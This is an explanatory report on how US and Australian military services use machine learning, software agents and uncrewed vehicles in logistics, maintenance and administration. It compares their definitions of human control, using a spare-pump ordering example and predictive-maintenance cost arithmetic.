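# Machine learning and autonomy in military logistics, maintenance and administration: human roles and risk controls

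## Support functions, the technologies and the documents that govern them

Military support functions are logistics, maintenance and administration, which keep a force supplied, staffed and paid and its equipment repaired. Armed services have long used computers to count stock and run payrolls. They now also use software that forecasts when equipment will break, plans supply routes, drafts paperwork and steers uncrewed vehicles. This software makes some of the judgments that mechanics, planners, clerks and drivers used to make, so the services have had to settle what people must still decide or check, and who may approve the software.

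Logistics covers storing and moving fuel, food, ammunition, spare parts and people. Flying a small load of parts to a ship is a typical task. The Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Strategy 2040* (robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence) lists small cargo deliveries among the possible missions for uncrewed aircraft, at least in areas where they would not come under fire.

Maintenance means inspecting, servicing and repairing equipment, and much of it involves deciding when to replace parts that still work. Navies have usually replaced parts at fixed intervals based on their average life, so some pumps are removed with years left in them and others fail early. The Australian Navy wants to use sensors and AI to replace those intervals with what it calls "maintenance-as-needed".

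Administration covers pay, personnel records, correspondence and document handling, which includes deciding whether a report is secret and when it can be declassified. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that uses AI to manage this work. According to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), the memo behind the programme attributed "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission to outdated classification procedures.

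### The technologies

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data without anyone programming those patterns in. In the pump example, engineers gather past records of each pump's vibration, temperature and running hours, and whether it failed in the following month. Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Given new readings, the model returns only an estimate, such as a 20% chance of failure within a month. A person or another piece of software must then decide whether that risk justifies removing the pump before a deployment, based on how serious a failure at sea would be. If the fleet moves from cold water to the tropics, the forecasts may be inaccurate because few pumps in the records ran that hot.

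Specialists call this supervised learning because every record comes with a known answer. Unsupervised learning looks for groupings in data without known answers. The Royal Australian Navy conflates the two in one passage, which calls algorithms "unsupervised" even though they begin with aircraft that a human analyst has labelled friendly or enemy.

Planning software can work without past examples. People give it a goal, such as burning the least fuel, and a set of limits, such as deadlines and the size of the hold, and it searches for the schedule or route that best meets the goal within those limits. The search is hard because the number of options grows quickly. A supply ship can visit ten ports in 3,628,800 different orders, and fifteen ports in more than 1.3 trillion. Some programs rule out many routes at once. If the first three legs already burn more fuel than a complete route found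 earlier, the program discards every route that begins with those legs. Other programs start from a decent route and keep swapping stops for as long as the result improves. Swapping is usually quicker but, unlike ruling out routes, it cannot prove that an answer is the best one. With either method, the answer is best only according to the data people entered, so the optimal schedule may well send a ship to a closed berth if nobody has entered the closure.

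A language model is a machine-learning model trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can draft a letter, summarise a report or answer a question by repeating that prediction. It can also cite a regulation that does not exist, in the same confident prose. Semper Admin, an online portal that Marines built for other Marines, has an *Artificial Intelligence* page that offers a manual of 100 prompts (written instructions for a language model) for Marine Corps office work.

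A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task of several steps using other software. If told to replace a pump, it might look up the part number, check the stock at three depots and fill in the order. The Australian Navy's older and wider definition is a non-physical system with authority to act on a person's behalf in non-physical tasks, or, colloquially, a "bot". Authority is the important part of that definition because an agent, unlike a language model that only produces text, can enter a mistake in the stock database before anyone sees it.

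An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or truck that needs nobody aboard. The Australian Navy uses "uncrewed" for craft that can still take a person, such as a boat with seats and a control station, and "unmanned" for those that usually cannot. American documents mostly use "unmanned" for both. Neither term implies that the vehicle makes its own choices, since a remotely controlled boat is steered entirely by a person ashore.

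The technologies can work in a chain. For example, a model flags a failing pump, an agent orders the replacement, planning software assigns it to a flight and an uncrewed aircraft delivers it. An error at the start affects every later step unless somebody catches it.

### Automatic and autonomous, combat and enterprise

The Royal Australian Navy offers its glossary as a stopgap until Australia's defence organisation agrees on a common vocabulary, but two of the glossary's distinctions are also useful outside Australia.

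The Navy distinguishes automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system follows fixed rules and responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time. A float switch that starts a bilge pump when water reaches a set level is automatic. An autonomous system "determines how to perform the tasks necessary to achieve a defined goal". It responds probabilistically, so people cannot predict its next action from a list of rules. An uncrewed boat that is ordered to reach a harbour and chooses its own course around traffic and weather is autonomous. Both the switch and the boat work without further human input, but only the boat chooses its own method. The Navy adds that fixed rules can still regulate an autonomous system. For example, programmers might let the boat choose any course that does not cross a line they have drawn around a coral reef.

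Some cases don't fit these definitions neatly. Route-planning software seems autonomous because it chooses how to reach a goal, but many such programs always return the same route for the same inputs. A failure forecast is probabilistic, but the model that produces it pursues no goal and takes no action. The Navy separately defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, which covers both the float switch and the boat. For support work, whether the machine chooses its own method seems the more useful test, because it lets a supervisor judge whether anyone could have specified the machine's next step in advance. The services have a separate scale for how closely a person stays involved while the machine works.

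The glossary also sorts AI by purpose. Combat AI supports missions by improving commanders' awareness, decisions and pace of operations, and it may draw on weapon systems and sensors or be part of an autonomous vehicle. Enterprise AI serves business objectives, which for the Navy include force generation (getting units ready) and sustainment (keeping them going). Both may use the same technique. For example, the same kind of image-recognition model could detect rust on a hull or a periscope in the waves.

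Most support software is enterprise AI, but some support work is also part of operations. An uncrewed craft that takes ammunition to a unit under fire is doing support work in the middle of a mission. Maintenance can serve both purposes too, since the Navy expects sensor-based repair to save money and keep vessels on operations for longer. Enterprise AI can also put lives at risk, because a helicopter's crew can die if software fails to detect a crack in the gearbox.

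### What the documents bind people to do

A strategy sets out aims. It tells staff, suppliers and allies where a service's leaders want effort to go, and it rarely obliges anyone to make a particular check on a particular machine. Three of the main documents on this subject are strategies:

- The Australian *RAS-AI Strategy 2040*, which the Chief of Navy, Vice Admiral Michael Noonan, released in 2020, describes a twenty-year vision and leaves milestones and performance measures to a separate campaign plan.
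- The Department of the Navy's *Science & Technology Strategy for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2021), dated 2 July 2021, covers both the US Navy and the US Marine Corps; its title is the department's term for the area where autonomy, unmanned systems and AI meet.
- The US Department of War's AI strategy came out in January 2026 as a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes its call for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components".

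"Department of War" is a secondary name for the Department of Defense, and official papers use both.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *NAVMC 3000.1* (2025), better known as the Marine Corps AI Implementation Plan, is dated 23 April 2025 and lists "actionable and measurable tasks". According to Semper Admin's entry on *NAVMC 3000.1*, the plan covers fiscal years 2025 to 2030 and is the means of carrying out the policy in Marine Corps Order 5231.4. An implementation plan of this kind assigns tasks to the offices it names and binds them to deliver, but a corporal who works with a spreadsheet may never need to read it.

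Marine Corps Order 5231.4, on data and AI, binds the whole service and took effect when it was signed on 11 March 2024. It requires AI capabilities to be responsible, equitable, traceable and reliable, which are four of the five attributes listed in Semper Admin's *SI Ethical Use*. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the name that an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to use for AI.) Under the order, according to Semper Admin's *SI Overview and Authorities*, the Service Data Officer has the final say on data and AI in the Marine Corps, chairs the two working groups that govern them and must publish the implementation plan. The Marine Corps also issues guidance, which ranks below an order. In December 2024 it sent its *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to every headquarters department and all the Fleet Marine Forces.

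A Department of Defense directive outranks the orders of any single service. It sets policy for the whole department and assigns duties to named officials. A presidential memorandum ranks higher still and can tell the Secretary to rewrite a directive by a certain date. These documents direct people inside the government. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, President Trump expressly ruled out any right enforceable in court, so a sailor could not sue under it if an AI system mishandled their file.

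A document's title is an unreliable guide to whether it creates duties. Hegseth's January strategy, for example, came with an instruction that AI vendors must contractually accept the department's right to put their models to "any lawful use", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The verbs are a better guide, since "shall", "must" and, in a directive, "will" create duties, while "seek" and "pursue" mostly do not.

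### Directive 3000.09 and the rules outside it

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best-known American rule on military autonomy, but it hardly applies to support work. It governs the design, purchase, testing and use of weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It expressly excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". An unarmed cargo boat that navigates itself across an ocean is therefore exempt. If the Navy armed the boat with a gun that tracks targets for its operator, the directive would apply, even with a person steering from shore. A model that forecasts faults in a missile launcher is a less obvious case because it works on a weapon, but the directive defines autonomy in weapons by the selection and engagement of targets, which fault forecasting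 does not involve.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a second approval at the same level before any unit may use them. Unarmed cargo drones and payroll programs do not need these approvals.

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People often describe the directive as stricter than it is. For example, NOTUS carries a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". In 2021, the Department of the Navy had already listed the idea that ethics demands human control at all times under "myths".

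The directive's wording may change. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as its latest update. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 text seems to be the latest public version, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

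A new version could move the boundary between weapons and support systems. CSIS favours treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring in software that does not itself fire a weapon. Just Security prefers tightening the present definitions. Even the broader definition would clearly exclude software for spare parts and payrolls, though a planning tool that serves both supply convoys and strike missions might count as part of a weapon system.

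Support systems instead fall under general rules on AI, safety and software. The White House memorandum requires every AI system that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor what the system does and take corrective action. The memorandum also called for a governance policy on AI in national security systems, again within 90 days, to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. The department's standard practice for safety, Military Standard 882E, applies to equipment of every kind. For software, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026.

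Australia makes a similar distinction between weapons and other systems, but with less formal procedure. The Royal Australian Navy promises not to deploy a weapon system that it cannot use lawfully, and it requires robots that are not weapons to be capable of operating within domestic and international law. Its uncrewed systems at sea must also meet safety regulations and pose a low risk to the environment, including when a vessel breaks up or goes missing.

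American rules for weapons and for support functions share the five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Directive 3000.09 includes them for weapons, and the Marine Corps order repeats them almost word for word for AI of every kind. Both documents require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for what the system does. Neither defines what is appropriate for a mechanic given a failure forecast or a clerk given a drafted letter.

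## How the services define the human role

The Royal Australian Navy is more specific about who does what, and it distinguishes command from control. Command is the authority, which comes with rank or appointment, to decide what subordinate forces must achieve. Control is coordinating forces towards that outcome. For example, an admiral exercises command when deciding that a frigate must be ready for sea by 1 June, and the staff exercise control when they book the dock, the crane and the spare parts.

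Under the Navy's formula of human command and machine control, people set the outcome and machines may do the coordinating. The Navy expects decisions at sea to come faster than any person or team could manage, and it wants one control system that can direct many uncrewed craft at once. Operators who now steer single vehicles would instead direct and monitor groups of them. Work on spare parts rarely requires such speed. The more modest argument for using software there is that it takes over repetitive work and leaves operators more attention for the mission.

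The Navy sets the condition that "Human Command must maintain responsibility" for what these systems decide. The term "machine control" therefore identifies who coordinates the work, but not whether anyone is watching or could stop it. The Navy covers human oversight in a list of four types of control, graded by how much a person does.

### One spare pump, four types of control

The differences are easiest to see in a routine task. Suppose a frigate carries one spare seawater pump. On Monday the pump in the engine room fails and a technician fits the spare, leaving none in stock. The ship sails in four weeks, and the supplier needs two weeks to deliver another. The parts catalogue also lists an older version of the pump under the same name, with a flange that does not fit this ship's pipes. Either version costs 40,000 Australian dollars.

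Full human control means a person controls every aspect of what the system does, by hand or remotely. For example, a storekeeper sees an empty shelf, opens the catalogue, compares two versions of the part, types in a part number and sends the order, which the computer only transmits. The storekeeper has all the available information, can stop the order by not sending it, and is responsible for picking the wrong version.

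With a human in the loop, the system does part of the work but needs a person to complete the task. For example, the software detects that stock has fallen to zero, selects a pump and fills in the form, but does not place the order until the storekeeper approves it. If the software has selected the old version, the screen might show both versions with their flange sizes side by side, or only a name, a price and an approve button. Both screens meet the definition of a human in the loop. The storekeeper can stop the order by rejecting it, but the order also stops if the storekeeper is on leave, so the ship may sail without a spare. If the wrong pump arrives, the storekeeper is accountable for having approved it.

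When a human is on the loop, the system does the whole task, and a person may stop or change the result before the task is complete. If nobody acts, the task goes ahead instead of stopping. For example, the software might queue an order and release it after 12 hours unless someone cancels it. The order may be one of about sixty on the storekeeper's list, and it goes through even if the storekeeper never looks at it.

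The Navy's definition does not say when the task counts as complete, and the storekeeper's time to intervene depends on this. The storekeeper has 12 hours if the task ends when the order goes out, and another two weeks to call the supplier if it ends when the pump reaches the shelf. Blame is also harder to place, because the storekeeper chose nothing. The storekeeper could be blamed for failing to intervene, but that seems fair only if someone had told them to read the list and allowed time for it.

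With a human before the loop, a person sets the limits and starts the system, which then runs without human involvement. For example, a ship's supply officer might tell the software in January to replace any part costing less than $50,000 as soon as stock runs out. If the software orders the wrong pump in June, well within those limits, nobody will notice until the box arrives or, if it stays unopened, until the next pump fails at sea. The definition allows an off switch but doesn't require one, and people can't cancel an order they don't know about. The supply officer is responsible for the limits, and could have prevented this mistake with a rule that held back orders for any part with more than one version.

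The Navy's rule makes human command responsible in all four cases but does not specify which commander. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) partly addresses this for all three services, and covers logistics and maintenance as well as combat. Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for its actions and outcomes. The department's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who are more likely to work ashore than aboard a frigate. The role passes to another official as software moves from purchase into service, and officials must document the handover. Accountable Officers can delegate their authority but remain accountable, and nobody can transfer accountability to a technology.

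Everyone else also remains accountable for their own contribution. Along with the Accountable Officer, those accountable for the wrong pump could include the storekeeper who approved it, the supply officer who set the limits and whoever left two versions under one name. The policy ensures that someone is accountable but includes no method for dividing the blame.

The Accountable Officer must also make sure an appropriate "control model" is in place. The choice of model depends on the technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations, and the controls must be proportionate to the likely consequences. For example, an officer might reasonably let software reorder air filters unattended but require approval for helicopter gearboxes. The policy's examples of control models include "in the loop", "on the loop", "human-machine teaming" and "machine-machine teaming". The list is open-ended but does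 not include "before the loop", and the policy does not explain who can stop what in either kind of teaming.

### Where command ends and control begins

Human command, machine control works best when people can state the whole outcome in advance. An instruction such as "keep one working spare aboard" leaves some priorities unstated. If the depot has one correct pump left and two frigates need it, software that sends it to the nearer ship also decides which ship sails without a spare, a priority commanders normally set. Or the right pump might arrive three days after the sailing date, while a substitute that needs an adaptor could come tomorrow. Choosing a supplier then also determines when the ship sails or how much risk it carries.

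Commanders can write priorities into the system beforehand, and the Navy's definition of an autonomous system allows such fixed rules. These rules resolve the conflicts that someone foresaw. For other conflicts, the software needs an instruction to pause and request a person's decision, which puts that person back in the loop for that order. A single system may therefore use several types of control in the same week, and labelling all of it "on the loop" would obscure the most important orders, which are the ones a person has to decide.

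### "Appropriate levels of human judgement"

American naval policy starts from the quality of human involvement rather than where in the process it occurs. The US Department of the Navy's *Science & Technology Strategy for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls constant human control a "myth" and presents as fact that ethics requires "appropriate levels of human judgement in employment of IAS" (intelligent autonomous systems). The weapons directive uses almost the same phrase but limits it to the use of force. The strategy sets no such limit, so its phrase also applies to support work, and its cover lists autonomous aerial cargo and casualty evacuation alongside missile defence.

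Judgement differs from control in that a person can exercise it once and then take no further part. On that reading, the supply officer's January rule would pass if the officer had considered the price ceiling and the kinds of part it would let through. Each of the other arrangements for the pump would also pass, so the wording rules out very few arrangements because of where in the process the person acts.

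In one respect, though, the US phrase is stricter than the Australian definition of "in the loop", because it requires judgement. A storekeeper who approves every form without reading it is still in the loop, since no order can go out without that approval, but is not exercising judgement. A US inspector could object on the basis of the phrase alone, while an Australian inspector would have to go beyond the glossary and cite the 2026 policy, which requires personnel to exercise "informed judgement and care" when they use AI.

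The American phrase includes no test for what is "appropriate" and does not specify whose judgement counts, when, or on what information. One supply officer might review every order above 1,000 dollars and another might read a monthly summary, and each could call that an appropriate level. The Australian types would show how the two arrangements differ, but not which is right. Weapons at least go through a senior review where officials can argue about what "appropriate" means. Even there the vocabulary is unsettled. In July 2026 Just Security published a complaint that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

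Guidance that the U.S. Marine Corps issued in December 2024 is more exact about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. System owners must ensure that users can readily tell which systems rely on generative AI and can accept or reject the output. Users become responsible for the output once they accept it, and they "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". In Australian terms, the user is a human in the loop.

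This suits a language model that drafts the pump order and waits for someone to accept it, but it suits the 12-hour queue less well, because there the order goes out without anyone accepting it. The guidance separately makes users responsible for decisions made with the help of generative AI. That probably covers the queue, although it is a stretch to say that a user who was asleep when the order went out made a decision.

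A Marine Corps vignette applies the idea to transport, with Marines affirming or rejecting AI output while software adjusts supply routes. "Affirm or reject" could describe either in-the-loop or on-the-loop control, depending on what a truck does before the Marine replies. For example, the software might propose a 40-kilometre detour around a downed bridge. If the new route takes effect only when a Marine affirms it, the truck waits at the bridge, and keeps waiting if the radio link fails. If the route takes effect at once and a Marine may reject it, the truck keeps moving but could be in a minefield before anyone objects.

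### The Australian Army's scale

A figure in the Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022) shows three levels of increasing autonomy, from remote controlled through optionally crewed to trusted autonomy. It pairs them with three ways of bringing the technology into service, called enhance, augment and replace. Enhancing means improving how existing equipment does its job, for instance by converting a truck so that a soldier can drive it remotely. Augmenting means adding an ability, such as letting a truck drive itself when the cab is empty. Replacing means bringing in a different kind of machine, and the Army's logistics example is an autonomous vehicle with no cab.

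"Replace" mostly refers to equipment, though the Army also expects machines to take over some dangerous, dirty or dull jobs from people. Not every truck has to go through all three steps, because the Army says that replacement is not the final goal, that enhancing and augmenting will often work better, and that the level of autonomy should match the role.

The middle of the scale is unclear about the human role, because "optionally crewed" means that a person can ride in the vehicle but doesn't specify who chooses the route. The scale is also of little use for the pump order, since ordering software is not a vehicle. The Army describes the human role in a separate table, taken from a concept for the whole Australian Defence Force. The table uses almost the same phrases as the Navy's glossary but gives some of them different meanings.

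| Phrase | Royal Australian Navy | Australian Army |
|---|---|---|
| Full human control | A person controls every aspect of the system | "Remotely operated": the machine depends on a person to steer and brake |
| In the loop | The machine does part of the task and a person must complete it | "Automatic": the machine completes pre-programmed actions; a person monitors and intervenes |
| On the loop | The machine does the whole task; a person may stop or change it before it finishes | "Autonomic": the machine achieves individual tasks; a person supervises |
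| Before or starts the loop | A person sets limits and starts the machine, which needs no further human action | "Autonomous": the machine plans several tasks to reach a goal; a person collaborates with it and relies on it |

The definitions differ most for "in the loop". In the Navy's definition, the machine cannot finish its task without a person. In the Army's, a person watches and steps in when necessary, which is close to what the Navy calls "on the loop". For example, an ordering program might follow a fixed rule that orders one pump whenever stock reaches zero. Under the Navy's glossary, the human is "before the loop", because somebody wrote the rule and nobody needs to act again. Under the Army's table, the program is automatic, so the human is "in the loop". The two services could therefore describe the same program truthfully and give readers opposite impressions of the human's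 role. Anyone who uses the phrase in a contract or risk assessment should state which meaning they intend.

Human involvement need not decrease as machines become more capable, although the Army's table is also based on the assumption that it does. A very capable planning program can require human approval of every route, and the fixed pump rule, which is very simple, runs unattended.

The Army's approach of judging the whole system is more helpful. A car that parks itself is not fully autonomous if the driver decides when to park. By the same reasoning, only parts of a purchasing program are autonomous if it selects the pump, the supplier and the delivery date but a clerk must start it each morning. The Army does foresee little human involvement in some support work. Its potential capabilities include immediate resupply of fighting units "with limited human direction".

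### What senior officers say about full autonomy

Major General Farrell Sullivan, then the Marine Corps' director of capabilities development and integration, said at the Navy League's Sea-Air-Space conference, probably in 2025, that a day may come "where we do go fully autonomous". He added that the services had not reached that point and that "that's not what we intend to do" (Straight Arrow News, *US military leans on AI and autonomy*).

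The article presents this as an answer to worries about autonomous warfare, so it is unclear how far Sullivan meant it to apply to supply. The article also mentions the Corps' Autonomous Low-Profile Vessel, a boat that takes supplies to Marines in forward positions. If such a boat finds its own way once a Marine has set the destination, the Australian Navy would already class it as before the loop. Sullivan presumably uses "fully autonomous" to mean a greater degree of autonomy, such as a force in which machines also set the destinations.

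Since then American leaders have talked more about speed. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told the WEST conference in February 2026 that he was "not satisfied with where we are in our AI journey", according to DefenseScoop. The same month, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Navy was considering a commander to coordinate robotic and autonomous systems across domains. On 30 September Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command for all the services. The command is meant to address a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). These developments don't retract what Sullivan said, but they do mean that a conference remark about intentions is weak evidence of where the services will be in a few years.

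Australian leaders have stressed accountability. Vice Admiral Noonan wrote in 2020 that warfare will remain "a fundamentally human activity". Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* summarises a more practical version given in 2026 by two defence officials, Paul Robards and Andrew Seedhouse. In their version, officers stay personally accountable for every decision, and AI serves as an analytical aid that ranks options and traces each one back to its source data. This gives the machine a narrower role than the Navy's formula allows. The aid would rank three pumps for the storekeeper, whereas a system exercising machine control could order one itself.

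### Whether a place in the loop is a power to decide

All these labels describe a person's position in a process, but a person can hold that position without deciding anything. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* describes the human role as drifting "from assessing evidence to confirming a recommendation", because operators under pressure tend to defer to the system. In a targeting example from an essay on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, a commander has ninety seconds to act on a system's recommendation. The commander is responsible for the result but neither built nor reviewed the system and cannot fully audit it.

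The problem for storekeepers is volume, since they seldom face a ninety-second deadline and can return most wrong orders to the supplier. If the software sends one storekeeper 240 completed forms in an eight-hour shift, the storekeeper has two minutes for each. If checking a part against the ship's drawings takes ten minutes, the storekeeper can check only 48 forms properly, one in five, and only by ignoring the rest. In practice, the software would make the choice for the other 192. Storekeepers also have an incentive to approve forms, because rejecting one means extra work that day, while approving a bad one causes no trouble until someone tries to fit the part.

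The services rely partly on accountability, which gives people a reason to check. But the threat of blame does not give storekeepers the eight minutes they lack for checking, and it may just teach them to keep records that protect themselves. The services also rely on training. The Royal Australian Navy wants exercises to teach users to "trust but verify" and avoid complacency, while the Marine Corps, in its guidance, prefers that users start from distrust. Either attitude helps only if users have something to check the system's output against.

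The Australian Department of Defence requires the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. If an order form were designed to display the catalogue entries behind the software's choice, a storekeeper could spot a duplicate name in seconds. Traceability gets harder when the software keeps learning. *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, published in The Strategist, raises this problem for systems that learn in the field. An ordering model that retrains every week on a ship's own consumption may have changed several times before anyone asks why it bought an old pump, so investigators would need a saved copy of the version that placed the order.

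The most promising part of the answer is the Accountable Officer, who must ensure a suitable control model and adequate training, and who may be able to change the workload or the screen. A storekeeper who has two minutes per form can point to that officer as the person responsible. But the officer has no standard for judging whether the review is adequate. According to the essay on The Cove, the March 2026 policy sets out principles but "does not yet define the operational standard". The essay was discussing targeting, but the policy also sets no minimum time or information for a supply clerk's review.

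One remedy is to ask for human review less often. The Strategist proposes thresholds at which a decision-support system must defer to a person before anyone acts on its recommendation. In the pump example, the software could release routine orders itself and hold those with a high price or more than one matching catalogue entry. If 30 of the 240 orders met that test, the other 210 would go out without human review, and the storekeeper would have sixteen minutes for each of the 30, enough to get out the drawings and measure the flange.

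## Predicting failures and guiding repairs

Under its plan for maintenance as needed, the Royal Australian Navy would first mine the data its ships already generate, then start collecting new kinds. The owner of each dataset is responsible, in the first instance, for labelling and storing it. Autonomous craft suit the plan because they transmit more data about their own condition than older vessels do. They also need it more, because an uncrewed boat has no engineer aboard to notice a hot bearing.

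The evidence of savings that the Navy gave in 2020 came from industry, not from its own ships. Some parts will also stay outside the plan, such as fuses that fail without any warning a sensor could measure. For these, replacement at fixed intervals or keeping a spare on hand will still be better.

### From a sensor reading to a work order

Predictive maintenance starts with sensor readings, such as the vibration of a pump's bearing, and repair histories. Technicians record when they opened the pump, what they found and which parts they fitted.

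The model uses these inputs to estimate the risk of failure, and software sends an alert if the estimate exceeds a threshold engineers have set.

A maintainer then inspects the pump. They might sample the oil, feel for play in the shaft or check that the sensor hasn't worked loose, since a loose sensor also vibrates. If they find wear, they open a work order, which reserves the part, the labour and a time. The Australian Navy would call this a human in the loop, provided that no order can open without the maintainer.

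After the repair, the technician records the condition of the old pump, and that record goes back into the training data. This step is easy to skip, and even a completed record leaves a gap, because nobody can find out whether a pump removed early would have failed that month. If the database lists it as a pump that never failed, the next version of the model may wrongly learn that heavy vibration is harmless, because technicians kept replacing the vibrating pumps in time. The workshop can reduce the problem by stripping the old pump and measuring how far the bearing had worn.

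### When early repair pays

Let *R* be the cost of an early repair, *F* the cost of a failure and *p* the probability that the pump fails this month. Leaving the pump alone costs *p* × *F* on average, and repairing it costs *R*. Early repair is therefore cheaper when *p* × *F* is greater than *R*, or:

*p* > *R* / *F*

If an early repair costs $10,000 and a failure costs $100,000, the threshold for repair is a 10% chance of failure. A pump with a 12% chance of failing is worth repairing even though it probably won't fail, because leaving it alone costs $12,000 on average. The cost of failure has to include consequences such as a tow, a cancelled exercise or damage to the engine that the pump was cooling. For a part that keeps a helicopter in the air, that cost is so high that the threshold falls close to zero.

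The rule assumes that the repair works, but new parts sometimes fail early, and technicians sometimes disturb something else while fitting them. If 2% of freshly repaired pumps fail within the month, the repair removes only the risk above that 2%, and the threshold rises from 10% to 12%. The rule also assumes that leaving a healthy pump in place costs nothing, and it ignores the months of use lost to an early repair unless planners include their value in *R*.

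In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 pumps, and 20 will fail this month. Without a model, those failures cost $100,000 each, or $2 million in total. Suppose a model flags 65 pumps, including 16 of the 20 that will fail. Repairing all 65 at $10,000 each costs $650,000, and the four failures the model missed cost $400,000. The total falls to $1.05 million, even though only about a quarter of the alerts are right. Repairing the 49 healthy pumps accounts for $490,000 of that, less than a third of the $1.6 million that the 16 failures would have cost.

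The maintainer's inspection can improve on this. If it costs $1,000 per pump and always separates the worn pumps from the healthy ones, the fleet spends $65,000 on inspections, $160,000 on 16 repairs and $400,000 on the four missed failures, for a total of $625,000. Each worn pump that a maintainer wrongly passes as healthy adds $90,000, the difference in cost between a failure and a repair. Five such mistakes raise the total to $1.075 million, more than it would cost to replace every flagged pump without inspection. Maintainers who see three false alerts for every real one may well start to dismiss alerts, which is the opposite of automation bias.

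### Rare failures and wrong records

The same model can lose money on a more reliable pump. In the example, it catches 80% of the pumps that will fail and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. Suppose that only five pumps in 1,000 fail each month. The model catches four of them and flags about 50 healthy pumps, so only one alert in 13 or 14 is right. Repairing all 54 costs $540,000, and the missed failure brings the total to $640,000, compared with $500,000 for doing nothing. With these error rates and prices, acting on every alert saves money only if about seven or more pumps in 1,000 fail each month.

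Healthy pumps vastly outnumber failing ones, so most alerts come from healthy pumps even if the model flags only a small share of them. Engineers can retrain the model on the newer, better pumps, which should lower its estimates and reduce the number of alerts. But they may have to wait a long time for enough failures to train on, because a navy with a few dozen ships of a class might see a given part fail only twice a year.

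The damage from wrong records is harder to notice. Technicians might, for instance, use a single code for every pump they remove, whether it failed or they took it out to reach a pipe behind it. If 20 pumps fail in a month and the records list 30, the model will overstate the risk by about half, at least if the extra ten resemble the rest. A pump with a true risk of 8% then appears as 12%, crosses the threshold and is removed unnecessarily. If the crew fixes a failed pump at sea and nobody logs the failure, the model counts that pump as healthy and understates the risk.

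The F-35 fighter's first logistics system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), used electronic parts records to judge whether a jet was fit to fly. *Weapon System Sustainment*, a March 2020 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes problems with those records. Users at all five sites the auditors visited complained that the records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS would then signal that a jet should stay on the ground even though maintainers knew the part was properly installed and safe. Squadron leaders sometimes accepted the risk and flew the jet anyway. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds, roughly the full-time work of 22 people.

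Those groundings did not involve a failure forecast, but a forecast built on the same records would have inherited their errors. The maintainers could overrule ALIS because they had fitted the parts themselves, but they would have had no such first-hand knowledge to check a probability calculated from thousands of other aircraft.

In January 2020 the Pentagon announced that the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) would replace ALIS. It planned to have ODIN in place by the end of 2022, but the change was still under way in 2023. The replacement has proceeded in stages, beginning with smaller and lighter servers that could run the old software. New servers make a system quicker and easier to deploy, but people still have to find and correct missing records for parts.

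### The Marine Corps' aviation prototypes

The Marine Corps had plenty of F-35 data, but Colonel Robert Petersen, who heads its aviation sustainment branch, said the data was "siloed" and nobody could use it in any meaningful way. In 2022 the Corps began to catalogue the jet's repair parts and consumables, the items that crews use up and replace. It started with the F-35 because the jet's supply chain is global and the Marines compete with allies for parts. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* reported in April 2026 that the catalogue covered every consumable, and that officials had used prototype tools to assemble two "notional" packages of parts and had started to pull data for the KC-130J, a tanker and transport aircraft.

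After its supply tools, the Marine Corps planned to introduce one that forecasts failures. The Maintenance Assessment Tool was due to go to a unit at Marine Corps Air Station Yuma, in Arizona, in the summer of 2026. It would use maintenance data and the conditions in which the aircraft will operate to estimate when parts will break. The Corps was still building the algorithms in April. Its aviation plan, published that February, had described the AI work as "isolated and underfunded", but officials said this was no longer true. The Corps has good reason to want the tool, since on average only about 62 to 64% of its aircraft were fit for their missions.

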